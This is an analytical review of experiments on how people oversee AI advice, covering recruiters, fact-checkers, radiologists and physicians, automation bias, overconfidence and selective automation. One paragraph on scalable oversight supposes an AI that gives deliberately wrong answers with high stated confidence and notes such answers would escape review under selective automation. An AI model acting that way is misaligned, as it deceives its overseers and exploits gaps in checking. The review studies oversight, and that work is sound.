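Dell'Acqua argues that recruiters with the better AI did worse because they followed it more. To support this, Dell'Acqua uses an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how often people follow the AI but is unrelated to who they are. The instrument here is the random assignment to the better or the worse AI. Comparing people who followed the AI often with people who rarely did would not be enough, since the two groups may differ in skill or diligence.

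In essence, the method divides the difference in accuracy between the two groups by the difference in how often they followed advice. On the ten-point scale, recruiters with the better AI scored 0.21 lower and followed advice 21 percentage points more often, which gives an effect of about −1 for going from never to always following advice. Dell'Acqua's own estimate is −1.08, significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for correct decisions is indistinguishable from zero, at −0.04 with a standard error of 0.08.

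The division is valid only if the assignment affected accuracy solely through whether recruiters followed the AI. But the assignment also changed the quality of the advice, how long recruiters spent and what they read about their AI. Better advice should raise accuracy and less time should lower it, so the bias could go in either direction. The estimate restates the gap between the groups in different units and cannot separate deference from reduced effort. Following the AI cannot in itself have been the problem, because always following the better AI would have raised accuracy.

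An experimenter could isolate effort by giving two groups the same AI with the same description and paying only one group extra for each error caught. Since both groups would get the same advice, any difference in accuracy would come from how people used it.

### Experienced recruiters

The worse AI mostly helped the 113 recruiters who said they had considerable experience. With it, they were right 3.1 points more often than similarly experienced recruiters with no AI. For the 49 less experienced recruiters, the gain was 0.4 points. Recruiters who had used AI advice before also responded more to the worse AI, spending 16 seconds longer on each application when they had it, compared with 7 seconds for the others.

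With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters were right about 84% of the time, compared with about 87% for less experienced ones. Since the AI was always right, every error came from rejecting its advice. Reduced effort cannot explain these errors, because a recruiter who had stopped checking would have followed the AI and been right. Experienced recruiters' independence may have helped them with a weak AI, but here it led them to reject good advice.

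These comparisons are less reliable than they look. Dell'Acqua does not report a test of whether experienced and less experienced recruiters responded differently, and the standard errors suggest that none of the gaps in accuracy would be statistically significant. The groups are also small, with 49 people spread over four conditions, or about a dozen in each.

Another study makes needless overriding more plausible, though. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and novices made teaching decisions with an AI that was right 80% of the time. The novices accepted more of its wrong suggestions but were more accurate overall, because the experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct ones. In most conditions, people using the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone.

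Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects AI advice, with one in which the person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Separate judgements did better in every dataset. They attribute the difference to people's limited ability to tell correct from incorrect advice. An overseer can have this problem of sensitivity even when she is working as hard as she can. Spending ten more seconds on a CV with little information about a candidate's mathematical ability may not help her.

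### Evidence since 2022

The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a postdoctoral researcher, still cites the study as a 2022 working paper. No journal version or direct replication seems to have appeared. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports reading hundreds of experimental papers in the field and finding open data for fewer than 10%. Collins recommends changing one's mind only slightly until independent, preregistered replications agree. Dell'Acqua did preregister the recruiter experiment, but embargoed the registration, so Collins could not check the paper against it.

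The closest successor is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 randomly assigned language models. They earned $15 a task and another $15 if expert graders gave the result at least 5 out of 7. For writing and analysis tasks, the graders also scored what the models produced by themselves. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the grade of its unaided work by about half a point, but the grade of the work people handed in stayed near 4.35 whichever model they had.

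People raised the scores of weak models' drafts from about 3.5 to 4.3, but handed in worse work than the strongest models could produce alone, which scored between 5 and 6. Recruiters with the better AI and the perfect one also fell well short of what the AI would have achieved unaided. Laziness is a poor explanation, because many participants could have earned the bonus by copying a strong model's answer. However, a person who gives the model only half of the brief gets a worse draft than the one Merali graded, and participants with newer models did spend less time on the task, by about 8% for each year of progress. Participants used the models in a plain chat window with limited access to tools, so the result may not apply to agents that do the whole job themselves.

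Better models sometimes improve the final work, even among professionals, so there is no general ceiling on the quality of assisted work. In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators a similar range of models. A tenfold increase in computing power raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and speed by 12.3%, and the less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

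Later hiring studies confirm that bad advice harms hiring decisions, but they don't repeat the comparison between a better and a worse AI of known accuracy. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022), 694 professionals involved in hiring assessed two CVs, one clearly more suitable. Participants trusted a human expert's recommendation more than an algorithm's, yet they favoured the less suitable applicant when the algorithm recommended that applicant.

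In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues varied the racial bias of a simulated AI in an experiment with 528 people. Without recommendations, participants showed little bias. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its choices around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). A worse AI alone evidently does not make people vigilant; Dell'Acqua's recruiters also knew how often theirs was wrong.

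Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, found that people who looked up more information about applicants ranked by an AI made better selections, and that people who looked up nothing chose poorly. Reminding them of their responsibility, or explaining what the AI might get wrong, did not change that relationship. Participants decided for themselves how much to search, so those who searched more may also have been more capable to begin with. People can also work less with very little loss of accuracy, as one group of fact-checkers did.

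Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied researchers who were checking the results of published papers. General-purpose language models gave them no measurable advantage, and those with AI assistance detected fewer major errors than those without it. The study compared having an AI with not having one, so it cannot show whether a more accurate model would have made the researchers more careless or left them fewer errors to miss.

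## Fact-checkers who worked less with little loss of accuracy

In Dell'Acqua's study, the recruiters who worked less also had different advice, so the study can't isolate how much accuracy an overseer loses by working less. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) kept the AI the same and varied how much of its opinion people could see. People worked somewhat less when they saw it, and the researchers estimate that this reduced accuracy very little.

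The participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and not professional fact-checkers. They read statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages and gave the probability that each statement was true. Anything above 50% counted as a verdict of "true", and 65.4% of the statements were true. Participants were allowed to look things up, and every page of the task had a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning another $20. After each statement, they were shown the right answer.

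The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to the word "true". They calibrated these probabilities against the known answers, so that about 80% of statements with a calibrated probability of 0.8 were true. They explained this in the instructions and used comprehension questions to check that participants had understood.

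### Where people beat the AI

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability that the statement was true. Their answers were used to measure V(x), the share of verdicts that were correct when the AI's probability was x. An AI deciding alone would answer "true" when x is above one half and "false" when it is below, and would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). If only accuracy matters, a person should decide the cases where V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x), and the AI should decide those where it is lower.

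At x = 0.5, the AI can only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. At x = 0.81, the AI is right 81% of the time, and people were right 79% of the time. People did better than the AI when x was between about 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range, although they could have copied its answer. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, as people were right on 73.5% of all statements and the AI alone would have been right on 73.3%.

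This rule counts all mistakes equally. It lets the AI reject a statement without human review even when there is almost a one-in-three chance that the statement is true, a level of risk that would be reckless with a head scan. For radiology, V would have to measure the harm avoided instead of the share of correct verdicts, and humans would probably review more of the cases.

The shape of V suggests that hiding the AI's probabilities from people who have to decide would make them less accurate, although in Athey and colleagues' model an organisation may do better with a less informative AI because people then work harder. Suppose the AI gives half the statements in a batch a probability of 0.33 and the other half 0.81. People who see these numbers are right about 73% of the time on average. If they saw only the batch's average, 0.57, V implies that they would be right 64% of the time. A statistical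 test found no evidence against V curving upwards in this way across its whole range. If people had stopped working as soon as the AI's probability moved away from 0.5, V would have dipped on either side of that point, and hiding some of the AI's information could have helped.

All of this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer arrived at it. The second stage tested that assumption.

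### Five ways to divide the work

In September 2024, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested five arrangements that they had registered the month before (*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024). Each of 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement, in random order. Two of the arrangements used selective automation, which left people only the statements that the AI was unsure about. The last column of the table shows the average human time across all statements, with zero time for those that the AI decided.

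| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No AI probability | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People | One of three levels (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No AI probability for individual statements | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 |
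| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 |

The predictions come from the first stage, and none was off by more than 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted from V. The researchers think this is because the statements GPT-4o is confident about are also slightly easier for people.

When people could see the AI's probability, selective automation was 2.6 points more accurate than having them decide everything, and it took less than half as much human time. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people were contributing something. Showing them the AI's probability on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V is nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so where a statement falls in that range makes little difference.

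The version that shows the AI's probability also leaves more statements to people. Per 1,000 statements, it takes 67 more minutes of human work and yields about two more correct verdicts. The version without AI advice takes about four and a half hours of human work per 1,000 statements and yields about 14 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, or one more for every 19 minutes of work. A publisher might pay for that work if a false verdict could damage somebody's reputation, but probably not if it only concerned a detail about a football season.

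### How much less people worked

People who could not see the AI's probability said they used an outside source for 69.4% of statements, and they clicked the search link for 41.8%. With the probability on screen, these figures fell to 63.0% and 37.2%, relative drops of 9% and 11%, and the time per statement fell by 8%. The three-level signal had practically the same effect on effort as the exact probability.

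People saved effort mostly where the AI was confident. When its probability was above 0.75, they spent 7.0 seconds less on a statement than people who couldn't see its assessment, and when the probability was below 0.25, they spent 4.4 seconds less. In between, the difference was 1.0 second and could have been due to chance. Dell'Acqua's model predicts this pattern.

The estimated 3.7-second difference in time is less certain than it looks. Every participant went through all five arrangements, so some may have saved effort in one block because they remembered how hard another had been. If one compares only each person's first block, the difference in time disappears. Outside sources and clicks still fall by about four percentage points each, but neither result is statistically significant. This comparison uses a fifth of the data, and its margin of error for time is nearly five seconds, so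 it doesn't rule out the original estimate.

Seeing the AI's probability raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points overall, because the information was useful. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether reduced effort had made that gain smaller. They used the verdicts people gave without the AI to estimate how informative a person's own view is at each level of recorded effort, then recalculated for the lower effort people made with the AI. At that lower effort, people's own information alone would have led to the right verdict 0.1 points less often, which is indistinguishable from zero. The loss was 2.7 points on the few statements that the AI rated as probably false.

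This calculation probably understates how much effort improves accuracy, because effort was not assigned at random. People are likely to spend longer on statements they find hard, which makes long checks look less useful than they are. The calculation also assumes that the three recorded measures capture every way seeing the AI's opinion affects a person's search. Those measures would miss someone who opens the same page for the same length of time but reads it less carefully.

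The loss was also small for the simpler reason that full effort added only about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. A participant who answered "true" every time without reading anything would have been right on 65.4% of the statements, and people who spent 48 seconds on each one, with a search engine available, were right on 68.9%. Working a tenth less therefore could not reduce accuracy much. A radiologist looking for a bleed could lose far more accuracy by working less.

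### Too much faith in their own findings

People did worse than the AI on the statements it was confident about, so they must have overruled it too often. Moehring called this a puzzle in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), because people sometimes rejected an AI that was 95% sure when following it would have taken very little effort. He said two biases could explain it: people may treat the AI as less accurate than it is, which the researchers call AI neglect, or they may overconfidently treat their own information as more accurate than it is.

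The participants were overconfident, even though they learned the right answer after every statement. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Overconfidence was worst among people who had not used an outside source.

To separate the two biases, the researchers estimated how people combined the AI's probability x with their own information, expressed as a probability s. A simple version of such a model is

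log-odds of the person's answer = b · log-odds(x) + c · log-odds(s).

If true and false statements are equally common and the two pieces of information are independent, both weights should be 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI slightly too little weight (b = 0.8) and themselves far too much (c = 1.6).

Professional radiologists made a different mistake and gave too little weight to the AI's predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. In the same simple model, the radiologists put a weight of 0.87 on their own reading, which was about right, but only 0.26 on the AI.

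Both biases can lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose a person's own evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1 and the AI's favours "true" by 4 to 1. Weighing both correctly gives odds of 4 to 3, a 57% chance that the statement is true. The fact-checkers' weights give 34% and the radiologists' weights give 36%, so both groups would reject the statement, but they need different remedies. Better evidence of the AI's accuracy might persuade the radiologist, whereas the fact-checker needs to find out how often her own searches mislead her.

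Weighing the evidence perfectly would have raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by 2.2 points. Removing overconfidence alone would have raised it by 1.7 points, and removing AI neglect alone by 0.1. These figures come from a non-preregistered analysis that assumes everyone combines information in the same way. Still, the gap between 1.7 and 0.1 is wide enough that overconfidence was probably the main problem in this experiment, well ahead of reduced effort.

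The researchers calculated that exaggerating the AI's confidence would improve people's accuracy only until they learned what its reports really meant. In their calculation, the AI reported certainty whenever it gave a statement at least a 75% chance of being true, with a similar distortion for statements it rated as likely to be false. People who took these reports at face value would be right 74.7% of the time, compared with the 73.5% they achieved with honest probabilities. Once they had learned what the reports meant, their accuracy would fall to 73.3%.

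### Replacing GPT-4o with a better model

Because V describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate how a newer model would change the results without rerunning the experiment. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, web access and had it assess 5,000 of the statements. By itself, it was right on 86.4% of them.

People would still get the statements with probabilities between 0.33 and 0.69, but only 13.9% of statements fall in that range with Sol, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Leaving those statements to people instead of the AI adds 0.4 points to accuracy with Sol, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o, because most of Sol's lie near the edges of the range, where people and the AI do about equally well.

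If people saw Sol's probabilities and made every decision themselves, their estimated accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower than Sol's alone. With GPT-4o, people who made the final decision were slightly more accurate than the AI alone. People's assisted accuracy still rises by about nine points when Sol replaces GPT-4o, so there is no sign of the dip in Dell'Acqua's model, but they improve by less than the AI does.

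No one in the experiment used Sol, so the estimate assumes that people would treat a probability of 0.95 from Sol exactly as they treated one from GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, doubtful cases came up constantly. Someone who sees one confident and correct answer after another may stop searching altogether, which would make V(x) lower than it was in 2024. Or she may start to trust the AI more than herself, which would make V(x) higher when the AI is confident.

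The answer key is also unreliable. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found that in 12 the official answer was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. If those 20 are typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%. With that many unreliable answers in the key, we can't tell from the data whether people add 0.4 points or nothing.

### Recruiters, radiologists and fact-checkers compared

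Agarwal and colleagues call their reduction in effort smaller than some earlier estimates, and cite Dell'Acqua for a fall of nearly 40% when the AI was more precise. But that figure compares the time spent by recruiters with the better AI and recruiters with the worse one, who were slower than everyone else. The fact-checkers' 8% compares people who saw an AI's opinion with people who did not. Recruiters with the better AI spent 7% less time than recruiters without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its rating favored neither true nor false.

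So the two experiments disagree less than they appear to from the headline numbers. The remaining difference is that an AI that was often wrong made recruiters slower than having no AI, while an undecided AI hardly changed the fact-checkers' time.

Expertise might explain this, since professionals may feel obliged to examine advice they doubt. The radiologists partly fit this explanation, as they took 4% longer per patient with the AI, even though most worked for companies that paid them by the case. They also saw a probability for each patient, as the fact-checkers did for each statement, so seeing the AI's confidence in each case does not by itself make people work less.

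Seeing the AI's confidence in each answer probably helps overseers choose where to save effort. A fact-checker who saw a confidence of 0.97 could move on and spend her time on the next statement, where it was 0.55. The recruiters knew only their AI's overall accuracy, so they couldn't tell which applicants deserved a longer look. Exact probabilities don't seem necessary, since three levels of confidence worked just as well for the fact-checkers.

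The people in these studies also differed in how much access they had to information the AI lacked. The fact-checkers could search the web, while GPT-4o could not. After controlling for whether a statement was true, their verdicts correlated only weakly with the AI's, so they could contribute independent information when its predictions were uncertain. The recruiters had only a CV that included little about mathematics. The radiologists were looking at the same X-ray as the AI and mistakenly treated its output as independent evidence. The AI's predictions made them more accurate when it was confident that a disease was absent but less accurate when it was uncertain, and did not help on average. The patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, did help.

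The radiology experiment varied private information directly, by showing the clinical history for some readings and hiding it for others. The AI's effect on accuracy did not measurably differ between the two. None of the three studies compared experts with lay people on the same task, or compared showing a probability for each case with showing only the AI's overall accuracy, so we can't tell how much either difference matters. A useful next step would be to give professionals the same AI and show half of them a probability for each case and the other half only the AI's overall accuracy.

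The radiology results support selective automation among experts. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most of the X-ray cases would be best left either to a radiologist without AI help or to the AI alone, unless radiologists could learn to combine the AI's readings with their own correctly. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that study, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating the roles of radiologists and AI systems in an editorial in the Radiological Society of North America's journal (RSNA, 2025).

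### What selective automation depends on

The fact-checking rule needs many cases with known answers. The researchers had almost 42,000 labelled statements to calibrate the AI with, and they needed the labels again to measure V. A judge whose task has no known answers can't calibrate the AI or measure V.

Calibration also depends on how one obtains the AI's confidence. When the researchers had GPT-4o state a probability in words, instead of reading it from the model's internal scores, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%, hardly better than calling everything true. Organisations that use a commercial system often have only the stated number. Recalibrating it against known answers makes the probabilities match, on average, how often claims are true, but cannot recover information lost in a vague or rounded reply.

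GPT-4o's errors were also ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to make false statements look true, and its confidence was often low when it was wrong. Scalable oversight has to allow for systems whose errors are deliberate. Suppose such a system gives a wrong answer and reports 97% confidence in it. The fact-checkers' behaviour suggests that, with full disclosure, people would spend several seconds less on that answer than if they had not seen the AI's opinion. With selective automation, nobody would check it unless the organisation also sent people a random sample of high-confidence cases.

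## Clinicians given wrong AI advice

A good AI is seldom wrong, so researchers studying whether experts catch its mistakes usually have to create the mistakes themselves. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists also saw suggested categories, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

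| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An invented AI is practical because a radiologist using a real tool that was wrong on 2% of mammograms would have to read about 600 to meet 12 errors. But we can't infer from the experiment how often wrong advice misleads radiologists at work. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 30% of the later ones were wrong. Someone who began with no idea of the product's accuracy, and who judged the first ten suggestions correct, could reasonably have expected about 92% of the rest to be correct too. Some of the drop may therefore come from misplaced trust that the experiment created. The bias may instead run the other way, if readers noticed several errors and became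 warier than they would be with a real product. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of clinical studies, concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening.

Both columns of the table also come from readings with a suggestion on screen, so the gap between them includes the help from correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones.

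*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks, some of which pointed to harmless features. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The result for very experienced readers is more encouraging than Dratsch's for experienced radiologists, but 30 readings per group probably means only three people in each.

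### Physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

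Physicians given error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed AI recommendations averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The diagnosis that physicians ranked most likely was correct 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

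These averages understate the effect of bad advice, because half of the flawed group's cases came with good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the flawed group would have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors. So physicians usually reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice, though some may never have seen it, because about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

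Every participant had training, so the trial can't show whether training works. Like Dratsch's experiment, it compares bad advice with good advice, so we don't know how physicians with no AI would have scored. It also can't separate low effort from misjudgement. The trial's registration, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, lists only two outcomes, and neither is time.

Wrong advice may mislead clinicians about as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from an AI. Sánchez cites an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It harmed their accuracy about equally under both labels.

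### Mistakes they would have made anyway

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant processed every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some.

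When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. At face value, more than two thirds of the agreement would have happened without any influence from the AI, and the 17-point difference might be chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctors listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. That comparison is biased in the assistant's favor because the doctors without it could not look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with the assistant's maker.

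More detailed evidence comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook and answers dermatology questions with cited passages. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer and its citations, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

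| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 473 | 467 |
| Correct | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Correct | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 44 of those, the physician had already been wrong alone, which suggests a lack of skill or knowledge. In another 17, the physician gave up a correct answer after seeing CORA's. Physicians would have caught 52% of CORA's errors if they had kept their first answers, but they caught 34% after seeing CORA's. This rate is q in the formula p(1 − q(e)).

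Physicians working alone were also wrong more often on the decisions that CORA got wrong (48%) than on those it got right (27%). A physician's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors she would catch.

Still, physicians most often ended up wrong by rejecting good advice, which accounts for 61 of the 128 wrong final answers. In 17, they gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong. Like the recruiters, these physicians were less accurate than the system they were checking, since CORA alone would have been right 87.5% of the time. Being more suspicious of all of CORA's advice would probably have made them less accurate.

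### Did they look less?

None of this shows whether the 17 were careless or persuaded. Eye-tracking is a more direct measure of effort. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas.

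The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers without the tool and only 39% with it. In these cases, readers' eyes also settled on the image slightly less often with the tool, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Taib and colleagues take this as a sign of "reduced search effort", in a passage quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

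Reduced search probably explains only part of the fall in detection. The rate at which readers' eyes settled fell by about 6%, while detection fell by almost half. The tool had also marked harmless areas in 14 healthy women, and readers correctly cleared more of these women with the tool than without it (39% compared with 21%). Readers using the tool were therefore less inclined to recall women in both sets of cases, which looks like the higher threshold for recall that Alberdi and colleagues proposed, in which a reader with a borderline case waits for the software to mark something. The gaze figures can't rule out a bigger change in search, though, because a rate doesn't show whether anyone looked at the cancer.

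The higher threshold may suit readers in actual screening, where about 8 in 1,000 mammograms contain cancer, compared with two thirds in the test. If a tool misses one cancer in ten, only about 1 in 1,000 of the screening mammograms it leaves unmarked will contain cancer. A reader who dismisses an unmarked borderline case in screening is then usually right, but doing so in this test lowered her measured performance.

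The time clinicians spend on cases gives little sign that AI reduces their effort. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in Taib and colleagues' study took 25 seconds when the tool showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' study took 10.7% longer with their assistant. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Physicians with access spent 519 seconds per case and those without it spent 565, a difference that was not significant. Their scores were also similar (76% and 74%), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

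However, radiologists can direct their effort differently without changing the total time they spend. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They took about 30 seconds per case with or without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). With AI, though, they gave more of their attention to suspicious areas, which RSNA presents as a benefit. This helps when the AI marks the right place, but a cancer elsewhere in the breast gets less attention, even though the radiologist is working just as hard.

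### Persuaded by the evidence

The software in Chanda and colleagues' study made physicians rate every cited passage before they went on. In 48 decisions, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

This is hard to reconcile with physicians accepting whatever an AI tells them. They seem more likely to have misread the citations, since a passage about the right disease and the right drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. Chanda and colleagues blame the display, rather than the physicians' judgement of the citations, for making wrong answers look well founded. But they also say that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, so at least some of the physicians' ratings were wrong.

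The ratings don't prove that physicians read carefully, since a physician could click "supports" after a glance or because she had already decided to switch. The groups are also small. A better test would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about ten past intensive-care patients on a scale of 1 to 10. Researchers measured how well these ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% means that the ratings no longer separated emergencies from other cases, and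 a larger fall means that participants worried more about the patients who were not in danger.

The researchers say this happened because participants could not reliably tell when the AI's predictions were wrong, not because they lacked effort or consciously chose to defer to it. The article gives no reading times, so this is better treated as the researchers' interpretation than as a measurement. It does fit their finding that marking the relevant vital signs alongside the prediction made no significant difference. Explanations also did little in an earlier study of biased AI predictions, where clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with the predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not significant.

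Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to a language model's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. This could be because the recommendation influences how they read the case, or because they never work through the case themselves.

#### When following a wrong answer is good judgement

The clearest evidence that clinicians can misjudge AI advice without putting in less effort comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists took slightly longer with AI than without it. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its advice helped only when they were unsure and made their assessments worse when they were confident.

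Agarwal and colleagues prove that treating an AI's advice as independent evidence can make it harmful, but that giving it too little weight can't by itself. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1, and the AI also reports 2 to 1 because of the same shadow. Her odds should stay at 2 to 1. If she counts the AI's report as a second piece of evidence, she gets 4 to 1 and may act on a finding she should have left alone.

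Radiologists who underweight an AI still follow its mistakes. For example, suppose a radiologist's own reading favours "no disease" by 3 to 2, and the AI wrongly favours disease by 20 to 1. With the weights estimated for these radiologists, 0.87 for their own reading and 0.26 for the AI's, she would end up favouring disease by about 3 to 2. If the two readings were independent, weighting them correctly would have led her to favour disease by about 13 to 1, making her more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

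A high rate of following wrong advice doesn't by itself show bad judgement. If an AI is usually right and the clinician's own evidence is weak, following the AI is the best policy, even though she will sometimes follow wrong advice. To show a distorted reading, an experimenter has to know how strong the clinician's own evidence was. Agarwal and colleagues found this out by having radiologists read the same patients' cases without AI.

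### Why screening can still improve

The largest trial in this area, MASAI, found a benefit. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported reading. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. This cut the reading workload by 44%, but that reduction was planned and doesn't measure how hard each radiologist worked.

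Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026. AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers (95% confidence interval 76.4 to 84.2), compared with 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) for standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

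These results are compatible with readers who are easily misled. Let m be the share of cancers that the AI misses. If having the AI raises detection by g percentage points among the cancers it marks, and lowers it by l points among those it misses, the overall change is

(1 − m)g − ml.

If l = 32, as in the eye-tracking study, and the AI misses 10% of cancers, its misses would cause readers to overlook 3.2 more cancers in every 100. To match the Swedish trial's overall gain of 6.7 points, readers would need to gain 11 points on the cancers that the AI marks (g = 11). With these values of g and l, readers would find more cancers with AI support than without it as long as the AI misses less than about 26% of cancers. The AI missed 35% in the eye-tracking study's test set, and at that rate readers would find 4 fewer cancers per 100 with its help.

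This is only an illustration, because the published trial results don't separate the cancers that the AI missed from the ones it marked, and the trial compared AI support with two readers instead of one. The same calculation for CORA needs no figures from other studies. If physicians kept treating CORA's advice in the same way, they would do better without it only if it were wrong more than about 47% of the time. Qazi and colleagues put errors into 50% of the cases they gave to the group that received flawed advice.

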